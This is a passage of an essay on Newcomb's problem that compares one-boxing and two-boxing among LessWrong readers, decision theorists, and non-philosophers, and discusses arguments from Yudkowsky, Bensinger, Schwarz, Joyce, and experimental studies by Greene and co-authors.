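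Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, replied that philosophers had been unlucky, because a persuasive technical theory recommended taking two boxes and nobody had yet worked out the more complicated theory needed to justify taking one. He was developing such a theory himself, and suggested that many philosophers might switch to one-boxing once they had a good enough account to read. He thought such a shift would show that they had no other important motive for two-boxing.

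The 2020 survey offers a rough check on this idea. By then Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had released a long paper on functional decision theory, a successor to Yudkowsky's earlier theory that also recommends one box, and Soares and Ben Levinstein had published an article on it in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Only about 10 of the 48 specialists surveyed chose one box, so there is no sign that specialists had converted to one-boxing. But three years is a short time for a field to change its mind, and Yudkowsky could say that the account was still not good enough.

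In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, Rob Bensinger called decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" and looked for other fields that did better. A commenter called 2box! objected that a more natural reaction to the experts would be "hmm, maybe they are right", especially since Bensinger agreed with decision theorists on many other questions. For instance, Bensinger had been surprised to find that 63% of them accepted his own view of time and only 13% accepted the main alternative.

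Bensinger answered that he already understood the arguments that lead specialists to take two boxes, so giving weight to both the arguments and the specialists' authority would count the same evidence twice. He compared the case to theism, saying that agreement with philosophers of religion on other topics would not make him more inclined to believe in God.

The point about double counting holds only if Bensinger has judged the arguments at least as well as the specialists have. If people who have spent years on an argument still find it convincing, this is some evidence that a critic has missed something. The comparison with theism is stronger. Specialists in philosophy of religion are far more likely than other philosophers to be theists, but few atheists find this troubling, since many believers presumably enter the field because of their faith. The weight that the decision theorists'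 majority deserves therefore depends on how they came to hold their view.

### Why do specialists favour two boxes?

Studying decision theory may help people recognize the better argument. The case for two-boxing depends on distinguishing what an act causes from what it indicates, which may take practice. If so, the specialists' majority is evidence for two-boxing. But the same figures would appear if people who already found causal reasoning natural were more likely to enter the field, or if teachers passed on two-boxing as the answer that well-informed people give.

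Few people have firm opinions about decision theory before they study it, so selection on entry to the field seems less likely than in philosophy of religion. Selection could still happen later, for example if graduate students who find the standard arguments for two-boxing unconvincing specialise in something else.

Commenters on Shulman's post offered similar explanations for LessWrong's one-boxing majority. Readers might have met unusually strong arguments for one-boxing, the site might attract and keep people who already agreed, or readers might be copying Yudkowsky. One commenter compared the site to a university department with an eminent supporter of a disputed theory. Her colleagues are likely to share her view, partly because she persuades them, but also because her opponents take jobs elsewhere and some people follow her lead. These explanations apply to both communities, so a one-boxer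 who dismisses the specialists' majority as orthodoxy has to explain why LessWrong's larger majority is different.

For both specialists and students, the surveys can't show whether the training or the opinion came first. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that the results are a guide to the truth. They write that philosophers' views would be one if philosophy tended to converge on the truth, but that it is unclear whether it does. They recommend the surveys for more limited purposes, such as checking claims about what most philosophers believe and informing future historians.

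Bensinger also guessed that aestheticians and historians of philosophy favoured one box more because they were closer to the general public. He thought philosophers of cognitive science were deep inside analytic philosophy but reasoned well enough to resist its bad arguments for two-boxing. One commenter pointed out that these two explanations together could fit almost any result, and Bensinger agreed that they deserved less credit for that reason. There may be little to explain, since only decision theory clearly differs from the other fields.

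The philosopher Adam Elga satirizes the idea that training helps in a dialogue called *Newcomb University*. In it, experts in avoiding electric shocks put their fingers into outlets and get shocked, while children, animals and freshmen stay safe. An expert explains that the freshmen are irrational because they haven't taken his course in advanced causal decision theory.

### If two-boxers are rational, why aren't they rich?

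Elga's joke draws on the best-known complaint against two-boxers, "Why Ain'cha Rich?", which the philosopher David Lewis used as the title of a paper. One-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Bensinger relies on the same comparison when he ranks fields higher if more of their members would collect the million.

Two-boxers' standard reply, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Why ain'cha rich?*, is that one-boxers tend to end up with more money, but not because they choose better. The predictor has offered most one-boxers a chance at the million and most two-boxers none. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that, as a result, most people who choose rationally leave with $1,000, while nearly all who choose irrationally leave with a million.

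James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, gave a similar answer in a 1999 book, which Preston Greene and his co-authors discuss in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*. Joyce's two-boxer admits that it would be better to be the type of person who takes one box, and that it would be good news to learn that she was. But Joyce holds that this gives her no reason to leave $1,000 behind once the prediction has been made. He distinguishes an act's value as news from its value as a means of bringing about good results. He thinks that people feel torn because these two values conflict, and that only the second should guide a choice.

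PhilosophyStudent, a commenter on Shulman's post, suspected that many LessWrong readers and philosophers were answering different questions. Two-boxing philosophers generally agree that someone who could choose a decision method in advance should choose one that takes one box. They deny only that taking one box is the rational decision when the time comes. On this account, some people who seem to disagree about Newcomb's problem agree about both questions.

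Yudkowsky rejected the separation, arguing that a rational method should produce rational decisions. He imagined an agent that follows causal decision theory and can rewrite its own method at 7 p.m. The agent would rewrite itself to take one box whenever the predictor examined it after 7 p.m., because the rewriting could affect that prediction. It would still take both boxes if the predictor had examined it at 6:59, even if the predictor had foreseen the rewriting. Yudkowsky concluded that causal decision theory must be mistaken, because an agent following it would choose to replace it. A two-boxer can reply that the change is worth making at 7 p.m. because it can affect later predictions, though it can't affect one made a minute earlier.

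Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, also questions whether one-boxers do better overall. He describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which the predictor puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in this new case, which leaves people who would two-box in the original with $1,001,000 and people who would one-box in the original with $1,000. Schwarz thinks neither case is more far-fetched than the other, so nobody can say which disposition pays better without knowing more about the world.

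One of Schwarz's readers objected that everyday life hardly ever resembles Newcomb's Revenge but often resembles Newcomb's problem, because people decide whom to trust by predicting how others will behave. Schwarz considers the two cases equally fair, but one-boxers also have a principled reason to disagree. The prize in Newcomb's problem depends on what people do in the problem they face, while the prize in Newcomb's Revenge depends on what they would do in a different one.

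Both sides accept the sums of money. Bensinger's ranking correctly shows which fields' philosophers would collect the most from the predictor, but a two-boxer would deny that this measures how well those philosophers reason.

### What do people outside philosophy choose?

Bensinger guessed that the general public mostly takes one box, based on a single *Guardian* poll that he said he had not double-checked. Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, who work on decision theory, collected all the polls they could find. Most groups other than philosophers leaned toward one box, but the largest polls came closest to an even split. Several of the most lopsided results came from LessWrong or groups that seemed similar to its readers.

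*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews three older sets of results. In 1974, after Martin Gardner discussed the problem in *Scientific American*, 652 readers sent in their answers. They were self-selected and had read an argument for each side in the article. MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979, with only 19 participants, who may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction. Shafir and Tversky tried to rule that out in 1992 by telling 40 participants that a computer program had made the prediction from an existing database.

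Greene and his co-authors then ran two experiments of their own. The table gives all of these results, with LessWrong's survey for comparison.

| Group | Chose an answer | One box | Two boxes | Two-box share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 483 | 169 | 26% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 19 | 17 | 2 | 11% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 26 | 14 | 35% |
| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 804 | 726 | 78 | 10% |
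| Greene and co-authors, experiment 1 | 99 | 84 | 15 | 15% |
| Greene and co-authors, experiment 2 | 92 | 31 | 61 | 66% |

In both new experiments, American participants imagined themselves on a game show whose host offered them $1,000. A machine had already predicted whether they would take it. If it had predicted a refusal, the show had transferred $1 million to their bank account. Otherwise, the show had transferred nothing. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing, and taking it corresponds to two-boxing. In the second experiment, participants read that the machine had made two million predictions without a mistake.

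The two-box share rose from 15% to 66% between the experiments, but the researchers had changed three things. They added a sentence explaining that the machine based its prediction on information it had collected before the show. They replaced two comprehension questions with four. They also recruited participants through a different website.

The researchers added the sentence to discourage the idea of backward causation, in which a choice affects an earlier prediction. They doubt that it explains most of the difference, because Shafir and Tversky had included similar information and still found a majority for one box. They give more weight to the comprehension questions. In the first experiment, these covered only cases in which the machine was right, which may have encouraged people to think that refusing the $1,000 would bring the million. In the second, they also covered cases in which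 the machine was wrong, which drew attention to the fact that the million was either already in the account or not.

Shafir and Tversky attributed one-boxing to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something they know they can't. Greene and his co-authors suggest instead that people use an unspoken rule of thumb, treating two things as causally connected whenever they are very strongly correlated. If so, many one-boxers would be making a reasonable choice in a slightly different problem, even by the standards of causal decision theory.

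This is a plausible explanation, but the experiments can't separate the effects of the three changes. The researchers also excluded about 71% of participants in each experiment for failing attention checks or answering any comprehension question wrongly, including questions about an unrelated story. Those who remained in the second experiment had shown that they understood what would happen if the machine was wrong, and they may have been more inclined to two-box before they read the questions. The results do show that "most ordinary people take one box" is too simple, because non-philosophers in the second experiment favoured two boxes at least as strongly as philosophers who chose an answer.

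The figure of 30% for philosophers who chose neither answer in the 2020 PhilPapers survey excludes people unfamiliar with the problem, although the researchers describe it as including them when they compare their own results with the survey's.

### Why doesn't an answer reveal a theory?

The experiments also tested whether two-boxers thought like causal decision theorists. Participants imagined waking up the next morning with no memory of their choice and said which choice they would prefer to have made. On Joyce's account, a thoughtful two-boxer should hope to learn that she refused the $1,000, since she would then almost certainly be rich. In the second experiment, only five of the 61 two-boxers gave that answer, while the other 56 preferred to learn that they had taken the money. Some may have wanted to seem consistent, but the result does not support the idea that untrained two-boxers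 rely on Joyce's distinction.

One-boxers also differ in their reasons. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, he found that few one-boxers reasoned as evidential decision theorists. Instead, they argued that committing oneself to one box makes the predictor likely to supply the million. After some discussion, many agreed that this argument also supports taking one box when both boxes are transparent, a case in which evidential decision theory recommends taking both. Schwarz accepts that people who know about the problem before the prediction should commit themselves if they can, but he thinks they would later be carrying out a plan rather than making a decision.

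Even a causal decision theorist can have a reason to take one box. The philosopher Dilip Ninan argues that anyone facing the problem should give at least a little credence to the idea that the choice affects the contents of the boxes. With the standard sums and a perfect predictor, very little is enough. Let *c* be the probability of such an influence. Taking one box gains $999,000 if the influence exists and loses $1,000 if it doesn't, so it has the higher expected value when

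999,000*c* > 1,000(1 − *c*)

which holds whenever *c* is above 0.001, or one in a thousand.

People who are unsure which decision theory is correct may also take one box as a hedge. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2019) argue in *The evidentialist's wager* that altruistic agents should hedge this way, following evidential decision theory even when they are significantly more confident in causal decision theory. Shulman, a co-author, had polled LessWrong readers on their confidence to see whether hedging explained the one-boxing there. A majority said they were at least 99% confident in one-boxing, so most don't seem to have been hedging.

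Hedging also complicates the argument for deferring to specialists. In an earlier post, *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem*, Shulman observed that the specialists' preference for two boxes in 2009 fell far short of the thousand-to-one confidence needed to justify taking both. The same is true of the 2020 figures. Someone who deferred completely, using the specialists' split as a measure of confidence, would give 78% to the theory that recommends two boxes and 22% to the one that recommends one. Weighted by those probabilities, the potential loss is $780 for taking one box and about $220,000 for taking both. A person who trusted the specialists about the theory and thought it reasonable to hedge in this way would therefore take one box.
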